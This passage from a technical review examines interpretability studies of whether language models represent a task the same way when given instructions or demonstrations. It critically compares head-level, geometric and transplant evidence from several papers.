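Here $P_{t,s}$ is the set of prompts for task $t$ in style $s$ (instructions or demonstrations) that the model answers correctly, $W_t$ is the word list, and the bracket equals 1 if any of the head's top ten tokens is on the list and 0 otherwise. For example, if the model answers 200 instruction prompts about capitals correctly, and a head's top ten tokens include "city" or another listed word on 24 of them, the fraction is 12% and the head qualifies for instructions.

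These are some of the outputs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Head | Prompt | Among the top decoded words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 16, head 25 | The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| Layer 16, head 25 | England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| Layer 16, head 25 | The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| Layer 13, head 22 | The antonym of push is | opposite, reverse |
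| Layer 13, head 22 | dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | multiple, extended |

In the first three rows, the query changes along with the task, so head 25 may be responding to the query rather than the task. It might write "cities" whenever the query is a country and "companies" whenever it is a product. Layer 17, head 4 gives a cleaner comparison because the queries are countries both times. Its top words include "cities" and "towns" after demonstrations of capitals, and "currency" and "money" after demonstrations of currencies, so the difference must come from the task.

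### The same heads under both kinds of prompt

On average over the 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads are common to instructions and demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues compared the instruction list for each task with the demonstration list for every other task, and found that unrelated tasks often have distinct sets of heads. Their example is translation. The 73% overlap is therefore unlikely to be an accident of long lists or of heads clustered in the same layers, because either should make the lists for unrelated tasks overlap about as much.

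Similar tasks share many heads, particularly tasks that ask for a fact about something. This is partly because a head qualifies for a task by writing words from that task's list. Naming a park's country and naming a landmark's country have almost the same list, with words such as "country" and "nation", so a head that writes "country" can qualify for both. Capitals and currencies have different lists, but a head can still qualify for both by writing "cities" for one and "currency" for the other. An overlap in heads therefore can't show on its own that they carry the same information under both prompts. That requires examining what their outputs do.

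### Putting the outputs into a bare prompt

Researchers can sometimes decode a word from a model even if that word plays no part in the model's answer. For example, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the identity of the task can be decoded throughout a series of examples, but a representation that can transfer the task to another prompt appears only at certain tokens.

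Yang and colleagues therefore patched the lexical task heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts of one style and multiplied the average by a scaling factor. They then gave the model only a query, such as "Japan:", and replaced the outputs of all the task's lexical task heads at once with these scaled averages. They used queries that the model had answered incorrectly without patching.

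They repeated this with averages from demonstrations and from several instruction wordings, keeping the heads and the receiving prompts the same. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever prompts the averages came from. As a control, they tried to restore capitals using averages from prompts for a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is". These averages did not produce the same gain, even though the two tasks may share some of the heads. The patched outputs must therefore carry something more specific than an instruction to give some fact about Japan.

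The patching recovers about 10% to 90% of a task's performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism and matter more in some tasks than in others. On three two-step tasks, such as finding a park's country and then that country's capital, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

These figures show what the heads' outputs can do when amplified, not how much they contribute to an ordinary answer, because a scaling factor well above 1 makes the outputs much stronger than normal. The same limit applies to a separate experiment on writing code. Yang and colleagues found heads whose outputs decode to "Python", then amplified them while the model was completing JavaScript functions. In one published example, a factor of 1 left the JavaScript unchanged. At 6 the model wrote Python inside JavaScript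 comments, and at 10 it only repeated the word "Python". With a moderate factor, the model switched languages 90% of the time.

### From "city" to "Tokyo"

Lexical task heads write "cities", so another part of the network must produce "Tokyo". Earlier work on factual recall had found heads that extract attributes of the subject, which for Japan could include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads and identify them with the same thresholds as before, except that the decoded words must include the correct answer instead of a description of the task.

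They suggest that the lexical task heads act as a filter on the retrieval heads, so that writing "cities", for example, favours "Tokyo" over "kimonos". To test this, they gradually amplified the lexical task heads on prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. More retrieval heads then had the correct answer among their top words, and individual retrieval heads gave it a higher score. So the lexical task heads influence retrieval, at least when amplified.

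Retrieval heads also overlap between instructions and demonstrations, but this is weaker evidence for a common task representation than the overlap in lexical task heads. Yang and colleagues compare only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it answers "Tokyo" to both prompts about Japan, and some heads must help produce that word each time. The model could reuse a head that supplies "Tokyo" even if it represented the task in two quite different ways.

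### Weak activation and wrong answers

Even if both kinds of prompt use the same lexical task heads, one wording can succeed where another fails. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how strongly the heads respond. Prompts that lead to correct answers activate more of the shared heads than prompts that lead to errors, and the heads' output vectors are also longer on average.

When the signal is weak, other associations can determine the answer. The Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, is a Dodge. If a prompt asks who made it but activates the task heads only weakly, the model may answer with the film's title.

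As Yang and colleagues added demonstrations, more heads also qualified as lexical task heads and their outputs grew. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the number of these heads or the strength of their outputs. This is consistent with the heads accumulating evidence about the task, but the correlation only weakly supports the claim that they raise accuracy. Each data point represents a different number of demonstrations, so anything else that grows with that number would also correlate with accuracy.

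Yang and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled averages of their outputs on successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers but not all. Weak activation therefore seems to be one of several causes of failure, or else the heads depend on other components that the patch doesn't change.

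### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

Some prompts fail because they activate the wrong task. Yang and colleagues noticed this in prompts like "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name each product's maker, but "North Korea" could be either the maker or the country of the Hwasong-6, a missile. The model answers "America" instead of "Dodge".

To see what happens inside the network, they compared prompts containing the missile with prompts that had the same queries and number of demonstrations, but only clear ones such as "Gmail: Google". The missile prompts activated fewer lexical task heads for naming the producer, and activated them less strongly, but they activated the heads for naming the country more strongly. A single demonstration can thus shift activity from one task's heads to another's.

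They found the same pattern in a task with no factual knowledge in it, which was to pick the even number from a list. These demonstrations are clear:

- [2, 5] → 2
- [3, 4] → 4

If the second list is [4, 3] instead, the even number comes first both times, and the demonstrations fit "pick the first number" equally well. Accuracy at picking the even number was 94% with clear demonstrations and 0% with ambiguous ones. Again, the ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for picking the even number and more for picking the first.

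The 0% counts as failure only because the experimenters had the even number in mind. Someone who saw [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 might also pick the first number. The result is still useful for studying task representations because it shows that the heads' activity follows the task the model performs rather than the one the experimenters intended. However, this is a correlation, and Yang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the "first" heads made the model pick the even number.

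The decoded words for this task are also harder to interpret. On the even-number prompts, the heads write "pair", "two" and "duo", which could refer to evenness or to a list of two numbers. List length can't be the whole explanation, because the ambiguous lists also have two numbers but activate fewer of these heads. Still, it is much less clear that "pair" names the rule than that "cities" names the task of giving capitals.

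### How much depends on the definition

The definition of a lexical task head is permissive, since a head can qualify with only one listed word among its top ten decoded tokens on just 10% of prompts. Yang and colleagues varied all three thresholds. As expected, fewer heads qualify when the definition requires more matching words or a larger share of prompts, and more qualify when it considers a longer list of decoded tokens. These counts don't show whether the overlap between instructions and demonstrations stays near 73% under a stricter definition. The overlap could fall if many of the shared heads barely qualify for one of the two styles, or rise if the weakest heads are the ones that aren't shared.

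The word lists are another possible source of bias, because Yang and colleagues wrote them by hand. For example, the list for naming a product's maker includes "institution", and the list for plurals includes "ones". When they instead used lists written by a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model, they found comparable heads in comparable layers, so the result probably doesn't depend on a particular choice of words. But this check still assumes that a few words can describe the task. The study covers only tasks for which that is true, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether more abstract tasks work the same way.

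Many of the instructions also contain the words on the list. "The capital city of Japan is" includes both "capital" and "city", so a head could qualify just by copying a word from the prompt. Some heads do seem to copy. On "The antonym of push is", two heads in late layers write "ant", which is a piece of "antonym" and unrelated to opposites. But copying can't easily explain the overlap. Demonstrations such as "Korea: Seoul" don't contain the word "city", so a head that only copies would appear on the instruction list but not the demonstration list, which would make the overlap smaller.

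Restricting the comparison to correct answers probably has the opposite effect and raises the measured overlap. The restriction is sensible, and Davidson and colleagues used it too, but Yang and colleagues' own results show that failing prompts activate fewer of the shared heads. If the comparison included those prompts, some heads might drop below the 10% threshold for one style but not the other. The 73% is therefore an estimate of the overlap only for prompts that work.

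As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the logit lens misses heads that carry the task in a form that doesn't decode into words. Nadaf's results suggest that this omission could be serious. Across 72 combinations of task and model, he commonly found that adding a vector could steer the model but the logit lens could not read the result. He found the reverse in only 3. A tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, closed only 1 of the 14 gaps he tested it on.

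A model can also use a property without any word for it appearing in the decoded output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues used a lens that works better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The word "past" did not appear in the lens's output while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but it did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

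### Why 73% and 4 out of 20 can both be right

Davidson and colleagues' figure of 4 shared heads out of 20 and Yang and colleagues' figure of 73% come from the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. The wordings and tasks differ somewhat, but the figures appear to disagree mainly because the two groups counted different heads.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues used the standard procedure to find the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with the lexical task heads. The two sets were largely disjoint. Two of the paper's co-authors, Eric Todd and David Bau, had also worked on the original function vectors. Since the model has 1,024 heads, instructions and demonstrations can share most of their lexical task heads but few of their function-vector heads. To take invented numbers, a task might have 40 lexical task heads under each kind of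 prompt, with 29 (73%) in common, while the two lists of 20 function-vector heads have 4 (20%) in common.

A ranking by causal effect mostly leaves out the heads that name the task, even though patching them helps the model perform it. Two likely explanations are that the ranking patches one head at a time, which can miss heads that matter only as a group, and that it patches each head at its ordinary strength. Yang and colleagues patch all the lexical task heads together and amplify them.

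The ranking also averages each head's effect over all tasks, whereas lexical task heads are listed separately for each task. Layer 14, head 24 writes "French" when the task is translation into French and "German" when it is translation into German. Suppose a head like this raised the probability of the correct answer by 5 percentage points on each of three translation tasks and had no effect on 47 others. Its average effect would be 0.3 points, less than half the 0.675-point average of the top instruction heads in this model, so a head that was important for translation could still miss the top 20.

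Conversely, a head can have a large causal effect and still fail the lexical test. For example, GPT-J's function vector for capitals decodes to city names, none of which are on Yang and colleagues' word list for the task. A head with the same output would contribute to the right kind of answer but wouldn't count as a lexical task head.

The heads that most affect the answer when patched one at a time are therefore mostly different for instructions and demonstrations, but the two mostly share the heads that write a recognizable description of the task. The outputs of those shared heads also have similar effects when patched. Yang and colleagues' appendix compares the lexical heads with only one list of function-vector heads, so it doesn't show whether the heads that matter most for instructions are as separate from the lexical heads as those that matter most for demonstrations are.

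Both findings would make sense if the two kinds of prompt activated different heads at first and shared heads later. Yang and colleagues think the first stage probably differs, since the model has to infer the task from demonstrations but can take it directly from an instruction. Most of the lexical task heads in their examples are in layers 13 to 29 of 32. Davidson and colleagues add their function vectors after layer 11, early enough to influence those heads. Yang and colleagues did not test whether function vectors activate the lexical task heads. One test would be to add a demonstration function vector and an instruction function vector separately to the same bare query, and check whether layer 16, head 25 writes "cities" both times.

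## How similar the vectors are: tests by geometry

Lists of heads can't settle whether two prompts produce the same representation. A more direct check is to record the vectors under both prompts and measure the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths leaves a number that depends only on direction and is −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.6 between two vectors from a language model often isn't strong evidence of similarity, even though two random vectors with 4,096 entries almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

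### What a cosine of 0.9 can mean

Suppose that every vector recorded at the final colon contains a common part $\mathbf{c}$ of length 3, because all the prompts end in the same token and ask for a short answer. The capitals task adds a part $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, and the antonyms task adds a part $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1. If all three parts are perpendicular, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u},\ \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{w}) = \frac{3^2}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

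The two vectors have a cosine near 1 because both contain $\mathbf{c}$. Subtracting $\mathbf{c}$ from each leaves their task parts, which have a cosine of 0.

Real task vectors have a large common part. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) reports an average cosine of 0.58 for mismatched pairs of task vectors in models that handle both images and text. A cosine of 0.6 between an instruction vector and a demonstration vector for the same task would be unremarkable in such a model.

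The cosine can also be low when the two vectors contain the same task part. Suppose that instructions and demonstrations both produce the same task part, of length 1, but each style of prompt adds a part of its own, of length 3, and all three parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two full vectors is then only 1/10.

Subtracting an average before comparing the vectors corrects both problems. Subtracting the average over tasks removes what all tasks have in common, and doing this separately for each prompt style removes what belongs to that style. This requires a fair number of tasks, because subtracting the average of only two always leaves exactly opposite vectors. With fifty unrelated tasks of equal strength, the distortion in cosine similarity is only about −0.02.

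Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a weak and a strong version of the same vector have a cosine of 1. That difference in strength can matter, as with Yang and colleagues' weakly activated task heads.

### Inside the shared heads

Davidson and colleagues measured cosine similarity in the few heads that appeared in both of their top-20 lists. For each head, they compared the average output on the same task under demonstrations, under short instructions and under longer ones.

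A head's outputs under short and long instructions were more similar to each other than either was to its output under demonstrations. So even a head with a large causal effect under both kinds of prompt produces somewhat different outputs under each. Similarity was generally higher in later layers and did not differ between base and post-trained models.

The first result is hard to interpret because Davidson and colleagues describe no baseline comparison between different tasks, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the task. Prompt layout may also explain part of the pattern. Both instruction prompts consist of an instruction and one query, whereas the demonstration prompt has ten solved cases before the query. The two instruction vectors might therefore resemble each other more than either resembles the demonstration vector, even if the task part were the same in all three.

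The rise in later layers fits the idea that the two prompts' representations start out different and converge, but it could also occur simply because both prompts need the state near the output to favour the right kind of answer. Averaging over queries removes specific answers such as "Cairo" and "Lima", but not whatever makes the model produce the name of a city. The trend is also based on only a few heads per model.

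### The same task in two formats of demonstration

Opiełka and colleagues provide a useful comparison between prompts that both use demonstrations but look different. In their open-ended format, a demonstration of antonyms reads "Q: stationary A: moving". In the multiple-choice format, the prompt gives "hooked" and four options, "unhooked", "stale", "sturdy" and "sell", and the answer is (a). They recorded 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in all, and computed a function vector for each prompt.

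In Llama-3.1-70B, these function vectors group by format. Vectors from the same type of question have an average cosine of 0.90, while an open-ended prompt and a multiple-choice prompt for the same relation give nearly perpendicular vectors.

One possible reason is that the model has to answer with a letter in multiple choice and with a word in the other format. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by writing multiple-choice prompts that require the word itself, but the multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate cluster. They also restricted the vector to the three heads that were among the ten most important in all three formats. The outputs of these heads grouped by relation within multiple choice, but the outputs for multiple-choice questions were again nearly perpendicular to those for the other type of question.

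Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They reason that if models store concepts as directions, a shared concept should show up in the cosine similarity between vectors. The invented example above shows why it might not. If each format contributes a part of length 3 and each relation a part of length 1, the vectors for two relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.9, and those for one relation in two formats have a cosine of 0.1. These values are close to the published results, even though the relation part is identical in both formats. Distinguishing this case from two unrelated codes for "antonym" would require subtracting each format's average first, but the published comparison uses the full vectors.

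Their patching between formats gives some reason to think that a common part exists. These are the largest average gains from a single head in Llama-3.1-70B, in percentage points of probability for the correct answer:

| Outputs taken from | Inserted into | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 41 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 23 |
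| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 1 |

A head's output from multiple-choice prompts can raise the probability of the correct English answer by 23 percentage points, even though the function vectors in the two formats are nearly perpendicular. Some of this gain might come from removing the head's misleading output on the broken prompt. Transfer in the other direction, to multiple-choice prompts, fails almost completely, perhaps because identifying the task as antonyms isn't enough to determine which letter to choose.

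### Choosing heads for their stability

The similarity between formats could be low only for the heads that make up a function vector, and other heads might represent "antonym" the same way in every format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues also ranked heads by their consistency across formats, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. This is the ranking that shared almost no heads with the causal one.

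For each head, they put the cosines for all pairs of prompts, about 550,000, into one table. They then made a second table with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\text{cosines of } a_{\ell j},\ \text{same relation or not}\big)$$

Two thirds of the pairs that share a relation come from different formats, so a head can't score well by being consistent only within each format. Because the correlation uses only the order of the cosines, a constant part that raises them all affects it less.

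Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. In Llama-3.1-70B, concept vectors group by relation across all three formats, but they retain some information about format, since vectors from the same type of question have an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

An earlier version of the work, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), built concept vectors from three heads and tested them on antonyms, categories and translation. For the same relation, the average cosine was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors also depended on the number of demonstrations. With one demonstration they grouped by surface features, and the largest change toward grouping by relation came with the second.

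The same paper reports a failure on two concepts that are more abstract, "previous" and "next". The tasks included naming the day after Monday and finding the item next to a star in a row of letters or words. The vectors grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were letters or words, and there was no stable direction for "next". A format-independent vector may therefore exist for some tasks but not others.

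The measured stability of concept vectors is partly a result of the method, since Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property and measured the similarity on the same kinds of prompts. The similarity also doesn't show whether the model's output depends on these vectors.

### Steering with each kind of vector

To test this, the researchers gave models prompts that mix three demonstrations of a relation, such as antonyms, with two of English-to-French translation. Without intervention, the models tend to translate. For the query "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gives 49% probability to the first token of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector at the last token of the prompt and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

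| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works best when it comes from prompts like the one that receives it. A function vector taken from French prompts promotes the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one taken from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket that precedes a letter. The concept vector promotes "sweet" for all three prompt formats. The pattern is less clean across all relations and models, but concept vectors generally have smaller effects that vary less with the source format.

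Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models toward French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. Their language information therefore seems closer to "answer in a foreign language" than to "answer in French". With concept vectors, the output language comes from the prompt they are inserted into. When that prompt's demonstrations mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English prompts steered the model to the Spanish antonym.

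The contrast may have been exaggerated because Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, which amplifies a format part as much as a task part. In the 2025 version, function vectors made from many more heads worked best without scaling.

Concept vectors look the most like a common representation of the task, but they have almost no effect on a bare query, where no demonstration has introduced the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors are needed to start a task and that concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present. Concept heads might detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept heads might be a backup that normally has little influence. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

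### What this means for instructions

Two sets of demonstrations for the same task produce very different vectors when only one set is multiple-choice. A difference between the vectors from instructions and demonstrations could therefore also be an effect of format. This weakens the case for inferring from Davidson and colleagues' findings that being told a task and being shown it are different processes.

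How much this shows depends on which change of format is used for comparison. Multiple choice is a drastic change, because the model has to compare options as well as find an antonym. Changing the language matters less. In the 2025 experiments, function vectors for open-ended prompts still grouped by relation across two languages. Davidson and colleagues' instructions and demonstrations are closer to each other than multiple choice is to either, since both end in the same question-and-answer layout and require the same answer. A large difference between their vectors would therefore be more surprising than the one Opiełka and colleagues found.

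The missing experiment would compare the vectors from instructions with those from several layouts of demonstrations in the same model. If the instruction vectors were no further from the demonstration vectors than the vectors for different layouts were from one another, the difference between instructions and demonstrations would need no special explanation. Davidson and colleagues used a single layout for each kind of prompt, so their data don't allow this comparison.

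### How prompts arrange the possible answers

All of these comparisons are between average vectors or pairs of vectors. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how well a model's states separate the possible answers to a classification task. It used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the sentences to be classified, each to fit one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents, such as sarcastic or literal. The paper repeated the single-task experiments on two public datasets, AG News and TREC.

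If the task is sentiment, each sentence gives one point in activation space, and all the joyful sentences together form a cloud, which Kirsanov and colleagues call a manifold. They describe the five clouds with several measures:

- Capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate one cloud from the others. If there are $P$ categories, and separation stops being likely when one randomly squeezes the points into fewer than about $D^*$ dimensions, capacity is $P/D^*$. With five categories and $D^* = 50$ it would be 0.1, and with $D^* = 25$ it would be 0.2.
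- Dimension measures how many directions a cloud spreads in. It is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has dimension 10, and one with 90% of its variance in one direction and 10% in another has dimension 1.2.
- Radius is the largest distance between two points in a cloud.
- Correlation structure describes how the clouds line up with each other and with their own centres.

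Kirsanov and colleagues took these measurements at the last token and also at the tokens of the sentence itself, averaged together. Their instruction announced a text classification task and listed the categories. The demonstration prompts had 1 to 40 labelled sentences. They also trained soft prompts, short sequences of 1 to 20 vectors placed before the sentence and adjusted by gradient descent until the model classified well. A soft prompt doesn't have to correspond to any words. Compared with the bare sentence, the three kinds of prompt had these effects in Llama-3.1-8B:

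| Prompt | At the sentence's own tokens | At the last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Little change | Higher capacity from about layer 8 onward |
| Demonstrations | Higher capacity in early and middle layers, with lower dimension | Higher capacity than with an instruction, even with few demonstrations |
| Soft prompt | No peak near layer 12; changes only in later layers | Higher capacity than with an instruction but lower than with demonstrations, and only in later layers |

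Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the three methods work through distinct mechanisms. The clearest evidence is the difference at the sentence's own tokens, but this may have little to do with the task. Demonstrations raised capacity there by about the same amount when the labels were replaced with letters or shuffled consistently, so that "Joy" always became "Anger". Demonstrations that labelled sentences by topic also made the sentiments easier to separate in the middle layers, though less than demonstrations with sentiment labels did. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from reading similar sentences, which an instruction doesn't include. Adding unlabelled sentences to the instruction would test this.

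At the last token, the task matters more. Demonstrations of another task raised capacity for sentiment in earlier layers, but adding more of these demonstrations lowered it in the final layers. Soft prompts for another task lowered it further. While preparing an answer, the model apparently discards distinctions that the answer doesn't depend on.

A function vector captures what the states for joyful and sad sentences have in common, while capacity depends mainly on how those states differ. Adding the same vector to every sentence's state moves all the clouds together without changing the distances between points. Instructions and demonstrations could therefore produce states that contain the same function vector but have different capacities, and equal capacities wouldn't show that the states point in the same direction.

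### Well-separated states and wrong answers

Kirsanov and colleagues found that better-separated clouds did not always come with higher accuracy. The instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, although even a couple of demonstrations produced better-separated clouds. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples chosen, while capacity at the final layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had clearly higher capacity than the instruction.

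This is possible because capacity measures what an ideal classifier could extract from the states, whereas the model always applies the same output matrix to the last state. If the clouds are well separated but poorly aligned with that matrix, the model outputs a wrong label or a word that isn't a label. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to this mismatch. They propose training a separate classifier on the same states and comparing its accuracy with the model's.

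The 2025 study of concept vectors similarly found that the concept vector still matched the correct relation on some prompts that the model answered incorrectly. The model may have identified the task but failed on the particular word, or its answer may not have depended on the concept vector. Similarity measurements can't distinguish these explanations, but inserting the vector into another prompt or removing it from its original prompt could.

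The same is true of a cosine, high or low, between an instruction vector and a demonstration vector. To find out whether the part they share is enough to make the model perform the task, researchers have to replace one vector with the other and see what the model answers.

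## Whether one vector can stand in for the other: tests by transplanting

Suppose a researcher copies the state at the final colon of a prompt that gives an instruction, and does the same for a prompt that gives demonstrations of the same task. Call the copies $z_I$ and $z_D$. The researcher then runs the model on a query alone and overwrites the state at its last token with one copy or the other. If the two prompts produce the same task state, the answers should agree for every query $x$:

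$$F(x \mid z_I) = F(x \mid z_D)$$

Here $F(x \mid z)$ is the model's output on $x$ after the transplant.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) ran such a test in *Task Vectors Are Cross-Modal* (the first version of the paper that supplied the cosine baseline of 0.58 in the previous section). They concluded that a model represents a task in much the same way however someone specifies it. Davidson and colleagues got a less favourable result when they moved their function vectors between settings.

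### Transplanting a task onto a picture

Luo and colleagues used three vision-language models (LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2), which accept images as well as text and have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In the six tasks, the model has to give a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, or the colour or flavour of a fruit or vegetable.

Luo and colleagues specified each task with text examples, image examples or an instruction. For capitals, a text example is "Greece: Athens", an image example is a picture of a flag followed by the name of the capital, and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:". Each prompt with examples had five. They copied the whole residual-stream state at the last colon and used it to replace the state at the same place in a run on a single picture, such as a flag. They chose the layer for each model using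 30 validation cases per task and tested on 100 others. They counted an answer as correct if its first token exactly matched the expected one.

A picture is a demanding query for a vector that comes from text, because the two prompts have almost no wording in common. These are the average accuracies on picture queries:

| How the model gets the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
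| No task given | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples, transplanted | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | not possible | 18% | 43% |
| Image examples, transplanted | not possible | 20% | 31% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

The jump from 18% to 51% in Idefics2 comes from a comparison with an unusual prompt, text examples followed by a picture, so it doesn't show that transplanting is generally better than prompting. In the published cases, the model tends to respond to that prompt by repeating its input. Prompting with image examples is a fairer comparison. Transplanting still leads by 51% to 43%, but the lead depends on one task, giving the word for an animal's young, where the transplant scored 62% and the prompt 12%. Over the other five tasks, transplanting averages 48% and prompting 49%.

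The best evidence that these vectors don't depend on format comes from an appendix, where Luo and colleagues also transplanted them into text queries. If a vector worked mainly in the format it came from, vectors from text examples should beat vectors from image examples by more on text queries than on pictures. The margins are about the same. In Idefics2, text vectors lead by 23 points on text queries (65% against 42%) and by 20 points on pictures (51% against 31%). In Mantis-Fuyu, they lead by 9 points on text queries and 11 on pictures. Text examples give better vectors for both kinds of query, perhaps because the model doesn't have to recognize a flag or an animal before it can work out the task.

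### The vector from an instruction

That comparison involves only examples, in text or in pictures. For instructions, Luo and colleagues report an average over the six tasks in Idefics2. A vector from an instruction, transplanted onto pictures, did about as well as one made from five text examples. (An average of the two did better than the five-example vector, which the next section takes up.)

Five examples set a low standard for comparison here, because they fill only a single prompt, and Luo and colleagues normally average the state over several prompts to get a better estimate. They also ignored capitalization when scoring this experiment, because an instruction alone hardly conveys whether the answer should begin with a capital letter. This was reasonable for measuring whether the model knows the task, but it leaves out of the score one way the two vectors probably differ, since the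 examples do show how to write the answer.

In the appendix, Luo and colleagues compare the vectors more directly by plotting them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. The points group by how the task was specified in early layers but mix in later ones. There, for four of the six tasks, the vectors from the instruction, the text examples and the image examples form one cluster. The colour and flavour tasks overlap, possibly because a food's colour and flavour are correlated.

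The plot shows which vectors are neighbours but not how similar they are. An instruction vector for capitals will appear among the example vectors for capitals if it is closer to them than to other vectors, even if it isn't very close. Each instruction is also a single point, so the claim about instructions is based on six points per layer.

Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gives a mixed picture. These are some of the top words in Idefics2:

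| Task | Vector from text examples | Vector from an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | headquarters, cities, city | city, cities, headquarters |
| Latin name | species, genus, habitat | species, genus, animals |
| Colour | yellow, pink, green | colors, color, colour |
| Currency | currency, dollar, dollars | mostly symbols that aren't words |

For capitals and Latin names, the two lists are nearly the same. For colours, the examples produce possible answers, while the instruction produces the name of the category. The layer-by-layer plots are also broadly similar for instructions and examples. In both, the last token decodes first to the colon, then to words for the task, and finally to the answer.

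Luo and colleagues don't report the cosine similarity between instruction vectors and example vectors. In another experiment, they gave the same text examples to a vision-language model and to the text-only model it was built from, and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors. It was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The text-only model's vectors also worked at least as well on pictures as the vision-language model's own. That experiment gives evidence that both the vectors and their effects are similar, while the numerical evidence for instructions and examples covers only effects.

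Equal accuracy is a weak form of equal effect. If two vectors each give 50 correct answers out of 100, they could be right on the same 50 queries or on entirely different ones. Comparing answers query by query, including the wrong ones, would be more informative. Opiełka and colleagues went further when they compared vectors from different formats of demonstration. They measured how far apart the model's whole output distributions were after steering, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

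$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each next token $y$ after steering with one vector or the other. Suppose one vector gives "Cairo" 60%, "Alexandria" 30% and everything else 10%, and the other gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. Both produce "Cairo", so accuracy is the same, but the divergence is $0.3 \ln 3 - 0.1 \ln 3 \approx 0.22$, compared with 0 for identical distributions. By this measure, changing the source format altered the effect of function vectors more than the effect of concept vectors. Comparing an instruction vector with a demonstration vector this way would test the equation at the start of this section much more strictly than accuracy does.

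### Function vectors in each other's setting

Davidson and colleagues tested demonstration vectors on shuffled 10-shot prompts and instruction vectors on bare queries, and also swapped the settings. Accuracy dropped for both kinds of vector when the settings were swapped, and it dropped more for instruction vectors. In the OLMo-2 models, the two did about equally well in each other's settings.

A difference in difficulty between the settings can't explain this by itself. If shuffled prompts were just harder than bare queries, demonstration vectors should have improved when moved to bare queries, but they got worse. The four main models' scores with no vector added are also fairly close, at 15% to 20% on shuffled prompts and 8% to 15% on bare queries. Each vector seems to suit its own setting, a pattern that was almost absent when Luo and colleagues exchanged text and pictures.

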